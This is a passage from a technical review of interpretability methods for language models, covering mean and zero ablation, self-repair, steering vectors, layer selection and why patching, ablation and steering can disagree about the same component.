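Researchers can compute a separate mean for each token position or a single mean over all positions. In the Eiffel Tower template, a separate mean for the last position averages only the activations at "in". A single mean would average the activations at "The", "Tower" and "in" together, so using it would also remove information about the token's position in the sentence. Some of the damage would then be unrelated to Paris. Li and Janson used a separate mean for each position. Even when replacing activations with zeros, they left the first position unchanged. It holds a start marker that is the same in every prompt, and heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant.

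Separate means for each position work less well when the prompts don't line up, since position 5 may be a landmark in one prompt and a verb in another. An alternative is to average by role, for example over the last token of every landmark's name.

Averaging at each position also causes a problem when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt in the set has 20 tokens, the mean at position 20 is that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the mean changes nothing. Li and Janson therefore used one pooled mean for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

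The number of prompts matters less than one might expect. If a component's contribution has a standard deviation of $s$ across independent prompts, the standard error of its mean is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The error in the mean is $0.1s$ with 100 prompts and about $0.007s$ with the 20,000 samples that Li and Janson used. The example head contributes 3 or 1 with equal probability, so $s = 1$. With 100 randomly drawn prompts, its estimated mean would be $2 \pm 0.1$ and the measured damage to "Paris" would be $1 \pm 0.1$, which is accurate enough to find the head. A component that varies little between prompts has a small $s$, so its error is small.

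Testing more Eiffel Tower prompts doesn't reduce this error, because every test uses the same slightly wrong mean. The error has opposite signs for the two answers, which is another reason to test both prompts of each pair. Computing a separate mean from each half of the reference set shows how much the result depends on the sample.

The formula also assumes independent prompts. If most of the variation is between templates, one hundred prompts made from ten templates may estimate the mean little better than ten prompts would. At late positions that only a few prompts reach, the standard error is much larger. With four prompts, it is half of $s$. It's also better to leave the tested prompt out of the mean, since its activation makes up a quarter of an average over four prompts, compared with 1% of an average over 100.

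### Removing a few components, or keeping only a few

When researchers remove components that clearly matter, the choice of replacement value often makes little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, they used gradient-based approximations of patching to find the components that recurred in at least half of the examples. They then set these components to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with that from zeroing a random set of the same size and type.

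Removing the heads and MLPs selected for a task hurt that task barely more than removing those selected for another task. The difference was 0.7 percentage points under one selection method and 5.4 under the other. Sets of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

Li and Subramani then repeated the tests with mean replacement, computing a separate mean for each position over the tested task's corrupted prompts. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses from zero and mean replacement correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The conclusions about specificity stayed the same, though the differences for neurons rose to 36.1 and 30.7 points. These experiments removed whole sets of components and counted right and wrong answers, so they provide weaker evidence about small effects of single heads on the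 logit difference.

Setting heads to zero can still produce results that are hard to interpret. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of about 5 to 10 heads in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads selected on trivia questions reduced the score on all four reasoning benchmarks to zero. Zeroing the heads selected for reasoning lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, only from 30.0 to 26.6, or one question out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing any of the three groups raised the AIME score from 40.0 to between 50.0 and 53.3.

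The smaller model may collapse when the trivia heads are set to zero only because later layers depend on some constant output from these heads, which replacing them with their mean would preserve. The collapse therefore doesn't show that reasoning happens in the trivia heads.

The choice of replacement value matters much more in a keep-only test than in a removal test. In a keep-only test, the researcher replaces every component outside a chosen set and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. This tests whether the set is enough to produce the answer, while removing the set tests whether it is necessary.

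Oskin (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026) did both on a purpose-trained model with the design of GPT-2 small. Oskin treated each of the model's 46,080 MLP neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of a head's output) as a component, selected those that contributed most to each predicted token, and tried all three common replacements on them.

| Replacement | Removing the selected components changed the prediction | Keeping only the selected components preserved it |
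|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

The removal results are within seven points of each other. In the keep-only test, however, the same set of components looks partly sufficient with zeros and almost useless with means or resampled values. This test replaces nearly everything else in the model, so the kept components get most of their input from replacements, and any fault in those values has a much larger effect than in the removal test.

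Zeroing had an advantage that didn't depend on which components were selected. In Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token added up to about 20 times the net contribution in its favour. Zeroing removes all of these opposing contributions, so the model can predict the token more easily than when it is intact. On 12% of predictions, the model gave the same token even with nothing kept at that position. A keep-only result therefore needs to be compared with at least the results for an empty set and a random set of the same size.

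Small sufficient sets do seem to exist. When Oskin searched for sets that preserved the prediction with the other components set to zero, the median size was eight components, while eight random components preserved none of 115 predictions. In a separate search, Oskin replaced the other components with a linear prediction of what each layer would normally add. The median set had 18 components with this replacement and 16 with zeros. So the finding that a few components can be enough doesn't depend on using zeros, but whether a particular set passes the test can depend on the replacement.

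Li and Janson found a similar dependence when they kept 1,000 connections between components of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The divergence from the full model was 62% lower with optimal replacement than with means, and 88% lower than with resampled values. With the other replacements, automatic searches found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less divergence than the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand. With optimal replacement, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Someone who used only means could easily conclude that the hand-made map was poor, even though much of the problem was the replacement value.

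### Self-repair

Removing a component can also understate what it does, because later layers then compute something different. Oskin added up the contributions of the top 4, 16 or 64 components to the predicted token's logit, then removed those components. The logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum because the remaining components compensated for the rest.

Researchers call this self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, summarise the original experiments:

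- Wang and colleagues used mean replacement on the heads that copy the answer in the indirect-object task. Other heads then copied it instead (the "backup" heads), and heads that had opposed the answer did so less.
- McGrath and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of layers in Chinchilla 7B with values from other prompts of the same task. Other layers partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.
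- Rushing and Nanda (2024) resampled from a broad range of text. They traced part of the repair to the final normalisation step and part to a few late MLP neurons that normally oppose a head. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Removing a component usually makes the residual stream shorter. The model normalises the stream by dividing it by its length before computing the logits, so the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits even if their outputs don't change.

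Because of self-repair, a small effect from mean replacement in a sweep is weak evidence that a head does little. This is the same OR case that arises in activation patching, and the remedy is again to remove the suspected backups together with the head.

### Each replacement as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair is already present before anyone removes anything. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged statements as true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that were responsible for 53 to 57% of the margin between the two answers.

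Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then corresponds to a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation at its normal value, 0 sets it to the midpoint, which favours neither answer, and −1 sets it to the partner's value, as in activation patching. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which not only removes the neuron's signal but also pushes the model towards "false" more strongly than the neuron's value on the false statement does.

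A mean of 4.2 gives a dose of +0.1 on this pair, which is close to neutral. On another pair, the activations might be 4.6 and 4.4, and the same mean gives a dose of −3. When the two activations are close together, even a small distance between the mean and their midpoint gives a large dose.

Ahmad and colleagues worked out the doses that the standard replacements give:

- Zero replacement gives $2m/\Delta$, which is neutral only if the midpoint happens to be zero.
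- Mean replacement is neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but reached a dose of 5.1 in size on individual pairs. If 90% of the reference set has the same answer as the tested prompt, the average dose is +0.8, so most of the signal is still there.
- Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on which answer the drawn prompt has.

They then measured how 81 later units responded to different doses. Most of these were MLP neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues had selected them because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. A unit's contribution $E$ is the margin that the model loses when the unit takes the value it has on the partner prompt, with the core still under the same dose. For doses between −1 and +1, the contribution of a unit $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

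$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The intercept is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core's signal. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 units with negative slopes counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes and are relays, which pass on the core's signal.

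A counterweight pushes against the core's signal in the normal run. Removing the signal also removes the push, which looks like repair if one compares only the runs before and after removal. The contribution of a unit that switched on in response to damage would instead stay flat until the signal fell to some level, then rise. To test for this difference, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence of a gradual response, though other smooth curves might fit these intermediate doses as well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked.

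Ahmad and colleagues also went back to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of prompts. They changed the dose on two of the main heads that copy the answer and measured the responses of the ten mapped heads in later layers. Seven heads had straight-line responses, all with negative slopes, and five of these were backup heads. The steepest slope (−0.89, with the next at −0.13) belonged to a head that earlier work had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. One head's response was curved, but it became straight once they also controlled the suppressing head.

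Mean replacement of the two copying heads was close to neutral for the typical pair, but it gave a dose outside −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

Counterweights explain these cases well, but it's less clear how much self-repair they explain in general. The main experiments cover a single true/false task. In GPT-2 small, if the normal run is left out of the fit, two of the later heads fail the test and one earlier head passes it, even though the intervention can't reach that head. The responses also flatten outside the range from −1 to +1, so the line doesn't predict what happens when zero replacement gives a dose of −2. In other settings, some units may contribute nothing in the normal run and become active only after a removal. That would be genuine repair, which Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out.

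Checking the dose takes no extra runs if the researcher has already saved both activations of each pair for a patching experiment. For a single neuron, the researcher can then use the formula to find the pairs that fall outside the range from −1 to +1 and report them separately. A head's output is a vector, so the same calculation needs a direction to measure along, such as the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts.

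## What does steering show about where a behaviour sits?

Steering requires a vector, which the researcher has to build first. The usual recipe is a difference of means. To build a vector for a cheerful tone, the researcher runs the model on $N$ cheerful texts and $M$ neutral ones, saves the residual stream $h$ at layer $l$ each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\text{cheerful}}_{i,l} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h^{\text{neutral}}_{j,l}$$

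In a new run, a hook adds the vector at the same layer, multiplied by a steering coefficient $\alpha$:

$$h'_l = h_l + \alpha v_l$$

A coefficient of 1 adds the average difference between cheerful and neutral activations, and a coefficient of −1 subtracts it. Suppose neutral texts average 2 on one coordinate and cheerful texts average 5. A coefficient of 1 moves a typical neutral activation to 5, a value that later layers often receive. A coefficient of 4 moves it to 14, which may be far outside the normal range.

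*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes two common versions of the recipe. Activation Addition subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs. Two prompts usually differ in wording and topic as well as tone, and a vector built from a single pair includes all of those differences. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that a vector from one pair of descriptions didn't generalise well to a set of multiple-choice questions. To build their vectors, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used 50 positive and 50 negative texts, and Bas and Novak's *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) used 100 of each. One hundred prompts per condition is therefore a normal number.

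Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If every rhyming example is also set out in short lines, a vector for rhyme will contain the layout too. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, kept such differences small by using each multiple-choice question twice. One copy ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They saved the activations at the final letter of each copy.

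The answer words also need balancing. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, write each difference in a yes/no dataset as $\pm t + b_i$, where $t$ comes from the answer word and $b_i$ from the behaviour. The sign depends on whether "yes" or "no" is the matching answer. If each is the match equally often, $t$ cancels when the differences are averaged. If "yes" matches in 70 of 100 pairs, $0.4t$ remains, and the vector partly steers towards saying "yes".

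### Sweeping layers and coefficients

A steering sweep tests every layer, using the vector built at that layer and usually several coefficients. Panickssery and colleagues did this in Llama 2 7B Chat for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). They tried coefficients of 1 and −1 on 50 held-out questions and found the largest effect around layer 13.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the best layer in two stages, using the same seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first stage tried steering coefficients of 1 and −1 at every layer and picked the layer with the largest difference between the two results. The second stage tried eight nonzero coefficients between −2 and 2 at nine layers centred on that one. Raj then added the sizes of each layer's largest increase and largest decrease in the behaviour,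 and chose the layer with the highest total. In a 32-layer model, this search takes 118 combinations of layer and coefficient if the first-stage results are reused, compared with 256 for trying all eight coefficients at every layer.

Picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate the effect if it is measured on the same prompts. Raj therefore used separate examples to build the vectors, choose the settings and test them. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the examples used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the test examples.

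### Why the same coefficient is a different push at each layer

The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, because each layer adds to it. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports roughly exponential growth. Attention blocks and MLPs read a normalised copy of the stream, so the influence of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation it is added to. A vector of length 10 is a fifth as long as an activation of length 50, but a twentieth as long as one of length 200. Adding vectors of the same length at every layer could therefore make late layers look unresponsive even if they aren't.

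Difference-of-means vectors also vary in length between layers, which makes raw coefficients even harder to compare. Raj's normalisation deals with both. Let $m_l$ be the average length of the seven behaviours' vectors at layer $l$, and $r_l$ the average length of the unsteered residual stream there. Raj rescales every vector at that layer to length $m_l$ and calculates the relative strength of a coefficient as

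$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_l}{r_l}$$

If $m_l$ is 6 and $r_l$ is 60, a coefficient of 2 gives a relative strength of 0.2. At a later layer where $m_l$ is 9 and $r_l$ is 180, the same coefficient gives a relative strength of 0.1.

Researchers can also fix the relative strength directly. They scale the vector to length 1, giving $\hat v_l$, and multiply it by a chosen fraction $c$ of the activation's length:

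$$h'_l = h_l + c\,\lVert h_l\rVert\,\hat v_l$$

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, from 0 to 1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also uses a fraction of that length, partly because activations are longer in larger models, which would otherwise distort comparisons between models.

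Layers aren't fully comparable even when steered at equal relative strength. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the push from a given coefficient grew with the activation's length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The push was therefore about 2.5 times as large in absolute terms at layer 24, where the output became incoherent. It makes sense to try several strengths at each layer and compare the full response curves.

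Raj's best layers, counting from 0, were as follows. The ranges cover the seven behaviours.

| Model | Layers | Best layers for steering | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

The Llama 2 result agrees well with that of Panickssery and colleagues, and *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* found layer 15 best in Llama 3 8B. The range is later in Qwen2.5, so a layer number, or even a relative depth, can't be safely applied to another model family.

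Raj chose these layers using the same raw coefficients everywhere and reported $\eta$ alongside, so the layers were not compared at equal relative strength. A separate experiment fixed $\eta$ at 0.2 at seven depths and measured how steering one behaviour changed another. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the models' depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. This is some evidence that the middle layers are more responsive, although it concerns side effects rather than the behaviour the vector was built for.

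### What a steering peak means

A steering peak marks a layer from which someone can change the output, not necessarily one where the model normally produces the behaviour.

The layer where steering works best may not be where the behaviour sits, partly because the added vector stays in the residual stream, where all later layers can read it. If a vector for Spanish works best at layer 13, the components that respond to it might be in layer 20.

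Steering can work even at the last layer, where no later layers are left to respond. Leaving out the final normalisation, adding $\alpha v$ there changes the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by

$$\Delta\text{LD} = \alpha\, v \cdot (w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}})$$

where $w$ is a token's row in the output matrix. Any vector that points somewhat towards "Paris" will produce "Paris" if the coefficient is large enough, however the model recalls facts. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found something similar with output language in Qwen3.5-2B. At the last of its 24 layers, every nonzero coefficient tested turned almost all of the output for English prompts into Chinese characters.

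A failure to steer at one layer is also hard to interpret. The vector may be poor, the coefficient may be too small, or later layers may undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at a single layer changed the activations there, but the change disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers instead made the change last to the output. The information was probably usable in both cases, but a single-layer sweep would not have shown this.

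### Projecting a direction out

A researcher can also remove a direction instead of adding to it. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $\mu$ is the average activation at the layer, the operation is

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

If an activation has a coordinate of 7 along $d$ and the average is 3, the formula subtracts $4d$, which sets the coordinate to 3 and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. This is mean replacement applied to a single direction. Leaving out $\mu$ would set the coordinate to zero, which has the same problems as zero replacement.

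Srivastav used both operations on output language, taking the direction from principal component analysis rather than a difference of means. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. Srivastav ran 20,000 pairs of translated sentences through the model and, at each layer, chose the component that best separated the two languages.

Qwen3.5-2B normally wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese when given Chinese prompts. Steering towards English at layer 18 reduced this to 0.3%. Projecting out the steering direction at early and middle layers left the share at 89%, but projecting it out at layer 24, the last layer, reduced it to 17.6%. Steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23. Adding the direction therefore had its largest effect at earlier layers than removing it did.

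This is probably because later layers can restore the language after a projection, using other token positions or directions that carry it. A projection after the last layer leaves no later layers to do this. As with mean replacement, a null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence. Srivastav also found that removal didn't fully suppress the language, especially with Spanish, and concluded that the model probably represents language along several directions.

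### The layer that reads best is often not the one that steers best

It would be convenient to choose the steering layer with a probe, since training one on saved activations requires no steered runs. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this in three models that accept text, audio and images. (This isn't the group that mapped the indirect-object heads.)

One experiment steered each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B separately towards joy, anger or sadness, at strengths of 8% and 12% of the activation's length. Each combination of layer, emotion and strength was run on 20 prompts with five random seeds per prompt, giving 16,800 generated texts. A separate classifier estimated the emotion of each text, and the effect was the increase in the target emotion's probability over unsteered text.

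At the higher strength, steering for joy worked best at layer 18 (an increase of 0.194), anger at layer 17 (0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (0.040). The effect was close to zero in the first six layers and the last three, but the probe was most accurate at layer 27, the last layer. The table shows the combined results for all three models.

| Model | Layers | Reads best | Steers best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
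| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

Because the push was a fixed fraction of the activation's length, differences in length can't easily explain the gap. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests:

- Wang and colleagues had set two criteria in advance, either of which would count as a separation. The gap of at least five layers held in every model. The other, a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers, failed in every model (0.36 to 0.55). Layers that read well did tend to steer somewhat better.
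- In MiniCPM, steering towards joy at four layers together had no clear effect (0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.064 to 0.122). A peak in a model that barely steers may be mostly noise.
- The probe had learned from audio or images and was then tested on text. A probe trained on text might peak at a different layer.

The paper's headline result is that steering in the right zone is about 26 times as strong, but this compares four layers steered together (0.549) with layer 27 alone (0.021). Comparing single layers is fairer. Layer 18 alone gave 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, though its 95% interval just included zero.

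Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best after the model has represented the emotion but before its wording is fixed. They modelled the effect as probe accuracy above a threshold multiplied by the number of layers remaining, which had its own threshold. They fitted both thresholds separately for each model, and the formula matched the peak in Qwen but missed it by one layer in Phi-4 and nine in MiniCPM. Matching one peak with two fitted numbers is a weak test, so I'm more inclined to accept the general idea than the formula.

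Other studies also find that the relationship between the best layers for probing and steering varies. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) examined speech-recognition models. In one Whisper experiment, the probe peaked at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, while in one HuBERT experiment, the probe peaked at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. The best layer for reading information also depends on the decoding method. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe could detect number sequences at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but the model's own output matrix couldn't decode them until layer 20.

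The direction that classifies examples best may not be the best one for steering. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe directions and difference vectors classified examples about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%), even though they pointed quite different ways.

### Failures and false successes

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured the logit difference between the two possible answers at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, is the change in logit difference per unit of coefficient. A negative slope means the vector has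 the opposite of the intended effect.

In several datasets, almost half the prompts had negative slopes. If 60 prompts have a slope of +2 and 40 have a slope of −2, the average is +0.4, which could be mistaken for a weak effect on every prompt. Plotting each prompt's slope shows the difference.

The answer format explained part of the variation. Steering was easier on some datasets when the matching answer was "A" and on others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when building the vectors. Balancing keeps the letter out of the average vector, but it doesn't make the model equally responsive to both letters.

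Many behaviours had a median slope near zero. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the model may not represent the behaviour along a single direction, or that the behaviour may really be several behaviours. They steered each model at only one layer, after a sweep showed that the best layer was similar across many datasets, so these failures don't rule out an effect at another layer.

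Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, searched every layer in up to 36 models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested function vectors and task vectors, which are built from prompts containing worked examples, on tasks such as translation and antonyms. Performance varied widely between models. These methods and a third, based on comparing layers' predictions, gave several model families no improvement or made them worse, even after extensive tuning. The results are a good reason not to assume that a method that works in one model will work in another, although function vectors and task vectors aren't difference-of-means vectors.

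Strong steering also damages the text. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviour's score typically peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, while coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient increased. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 across their trials, compared with about 88 when they asked the model for the behaviour in the prompt.

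Damaged text can look like successful steering if the measure is too simple. Srivastav measured Chinese output by the share of Chinese characters, so one character repeated fifty times would get a perfect score. Srivastav therefore also measured repetition, and found that steering the last layer often produced loops. At a coefficient of 0.5, though, steering the last layer gave 98% Chinese with little repetition, so the damage depended on the steering strength.

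Steering in both directions is another useful check. Raj had a model rate open-ended answers from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added, as expected. For hallucination (making things up), the unsteered average was 1.86, and it rose to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. The hallucination vector had worked on multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended answers it probably just made the model less accurate.

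A matched control tests whether a steering vector's effect depends on its direction or only on its size. Raj compared each vector with 20 random vectors of the same length, and with 20 built from the same pairs after randomly swapping which member counted as positive. The average gain was 0.124 for the real vectors and close to zero for both controls. The real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile for random vectors in about 96% of settings, but exceeded the 97.5th percentile for shuffled vectors in only 72%. Shuffled vectors are a stricter control, presumably because they still point along directions in which real examples differ, such as "yes" against "no".

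Steering experiments need controls at each layer, because sensitivity to random vectors also changes with depth. At layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B, Srivastav's language direction produced 99% Chinese output, while random vectors of the same length produced 3%. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, random vectors partly changed the language too.

### Choosing a layer without a sweep

Several methods are meant to predict the best layer for steering from the activations already saved to build the vector. LayerNavigator scores each layer on how well the positive and negative examples separate, and on how closely the individual differences between them match the direction of the average difference.

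Nguyen and colleagues' TopoSteer instead measures how spread out the differences are. It first puts every coordinate on a common scale, then treats each pair's difference as a point and finds the shortest set of straight lines that connects all the points. The layer with the greatest total length scores highest. If the examples become more varied while the two class averages stay the same, this score rises and the separation score falls, so the two scores can rank the same layers in opposite orders. It isn't obvious why more varied differences would make their average a better steering vector, so the case for TopoSteer rests mainly on its empirical results.

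Nguyen and colleagues tested six personality traits, using about 700 pairs to build each vector. The table gives the average probability (%) of the intended answer when they steered one layer in each of the four smaller models.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
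| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 |

TopoSteer beat a random layer by 0.3 to 3.4 points, and neither TopoSteer nor LayerNavigator was consistently better than the other. Nguyen and colleagues count 10 wins for TopoSteer over LayerNavigator in 15 comparisons with one to three steered layers, but they use the better of two versions of TopoSteer in each comparison. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one. The other version, which ignores the lengths of the differences, did much better in Qwen2.5 3B, reaching 71.8% with one layer.

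W2S-Multi, a selector that learns from steering tests on labelled prompts, did better on average (81.25% against 78.90%) but took about twice as long. A sweep has a further advantage over TopoSteer and LayerNavigator for locating a behaviour, because it measures the effect at every layer and shows whether the peak is narrow or broad.

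## Why can the three methods disagree about the same component?

Patching, mean replacement and steering can disagree even in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that component $i$, such as a head or an MLP, always writes the same direction into the residual stream, multiplied by an amount $a_i(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$. The output is a readout such as a logit difference, and its sign decides the answer:

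$$s(x) = c + \sum_i b_i\,a_i(x)$$

Here $b_i$ is the readout's weight on the component's direction, and $c$ is a constant. Each intervention changes one term of the sum. In the table, $\mu_i$ is the component's mean over the reference set.

| Intervention on component $i$ | Change in the readout on prompt $x$ |
|---|---|
| Patching from prompt $x'$ | $b_i\,(a_i(x') - a_i(x))$ |
| Zero replacement | $-b_i\,a_i(x)$ |
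| Mean replacement | $b_i\,(\mu_i - a_i(x))$ |
| Steering by $\alpha$ along the component's direction | $b_i\,\alpha$ |

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proved the results for patching and for removal. The other two results follow from the same algebra. Khemais removed components by editing their output weights, but also proved that for a single component this is equivalent to changing its output during the run.

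Patching therefore measures how much a component's contribution differs between two prompts, while zero replacement measures its whole contribution on one prompt. Either can be large when the other is small. The effect of steering doesn't depend on $a_i(x)$, so it is the same whether the component writes a lot on that prompt or nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose two components each write +2 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, every weight is 1, and $c$ is zero. The readout is then +4 on A and −2 on B. The table shows the readout after an intervention on one component.

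| Intervention | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −2 |
| Patching from the other prompt | +1 | +1 |
| Zero replacement | +2 | −1 |
| Mean replacement ($\mu = 0.5$) | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Steering by +3 | +7 | +1 |

Patching one component from A into B changes the answer, but patching one from B into A doesn't. Replacing one component with zero or its mean doesn't change the answer to either prompt. Someone who only patched from A into B would conclude that each component is sufficient for the positive answer, while someone who only removed components would conclude that each is dispensable. Both would be right, because either component can produce the positive answer without the other. Khemais showed that the same can happen with any number of components greater than one.

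The results look less contradictory when measured as shifts in the readout. On prompt B, patching moves the readout by 3 points, mean replacement by 1.5 and zero replacement by 1. With an equal mix of A and B prompts in the reference set, mean replacement has half the average effect of patching, because the mean lies halfway between the average A and B activations. In an additive model, patching and mean replacement therefore rank components in the same order, but they can still differ in which components change the answer.

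The steering strength of 3 is the difference between the component's averages on A and B, so in this example a difference-of-means vector with a coefficient of 1 has the same average effect as patching. Adding 1 instead of 3 would have left prompt B at −1, and the component would have looked unimportant.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained on a lookup task. Patching the output of the first-layer MLP closed the whole gap between the two prompts (a median recovery of 1.04 on 20 validation pairs) and flipped the answer 85% of the time. After Khemais removed the relevant directions from that MLP's output weights, the model still answered 57% of the prompts correctly. The removal did a lot of damage, so the two results differ only in degree, but removal alone would have made the MLP look much less important.

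### A component that writes the same amount every time

Suppose a third component writes +5 on every prompt, and $c$ is set to −5 so that the readouts stay at +4 and −2. Patching this component changes nothing because it writes the same value on both prompts, and mean replacement changes nothing because that value is also the mean. Zero replacement lowers the readouts to −1 and −7, which flips the answer to prompt A and makes the component look essential.

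Steering along the component's direction also works, since the readout gives that direction a weight of 1. But the steering vector has to come from another source, because a difference-of-means vector built from this component's own output would be zero.

The constant component doesn't help the model tell A from B, but its value can determine the model's answer once the model can no longer tell them apart. Replacing all three components with their means gives +1 on both prompts, while replacing them with zeros gives −5 on both. In each case the model gets one of the two prompts right. An accuracy of 50% after a removal may therefore mean that the model always gives the same answer to both prompts, rather than guessing.

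Something similar happened in another of Khemais's networks. The task was to look up a key in a short list, and a marker indicated whether the prompt contained the key itself or a coded version. Removing directions from one head made the model wrongly decode plain keys on 93% of the tested prompts, although it still handled 96% of the coded keys correctly. Also removing directions from the MLP in the same layer reversed the error. The model then took 98% of the coded keys literally and handled nearly all the plain ones correctly.

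Khemais's measurements suggest that the constant part of the removed contributions was responsible. Its size was 6.3 and the average readout over the two prompts of a pair was 4.2, so removing it was enough to push that average past zero. Mean replacement over a balanced set would have left this constant in place.

### Using the disagreement to classify components

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) use the difference between patching and zero replacement to distinguish components that carry content that decides the answer from those that matter because the computation gets worse without them, whatever the prompt. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, is named after Sobol indices, a standard way of attributing the variance of an output to its inputs.

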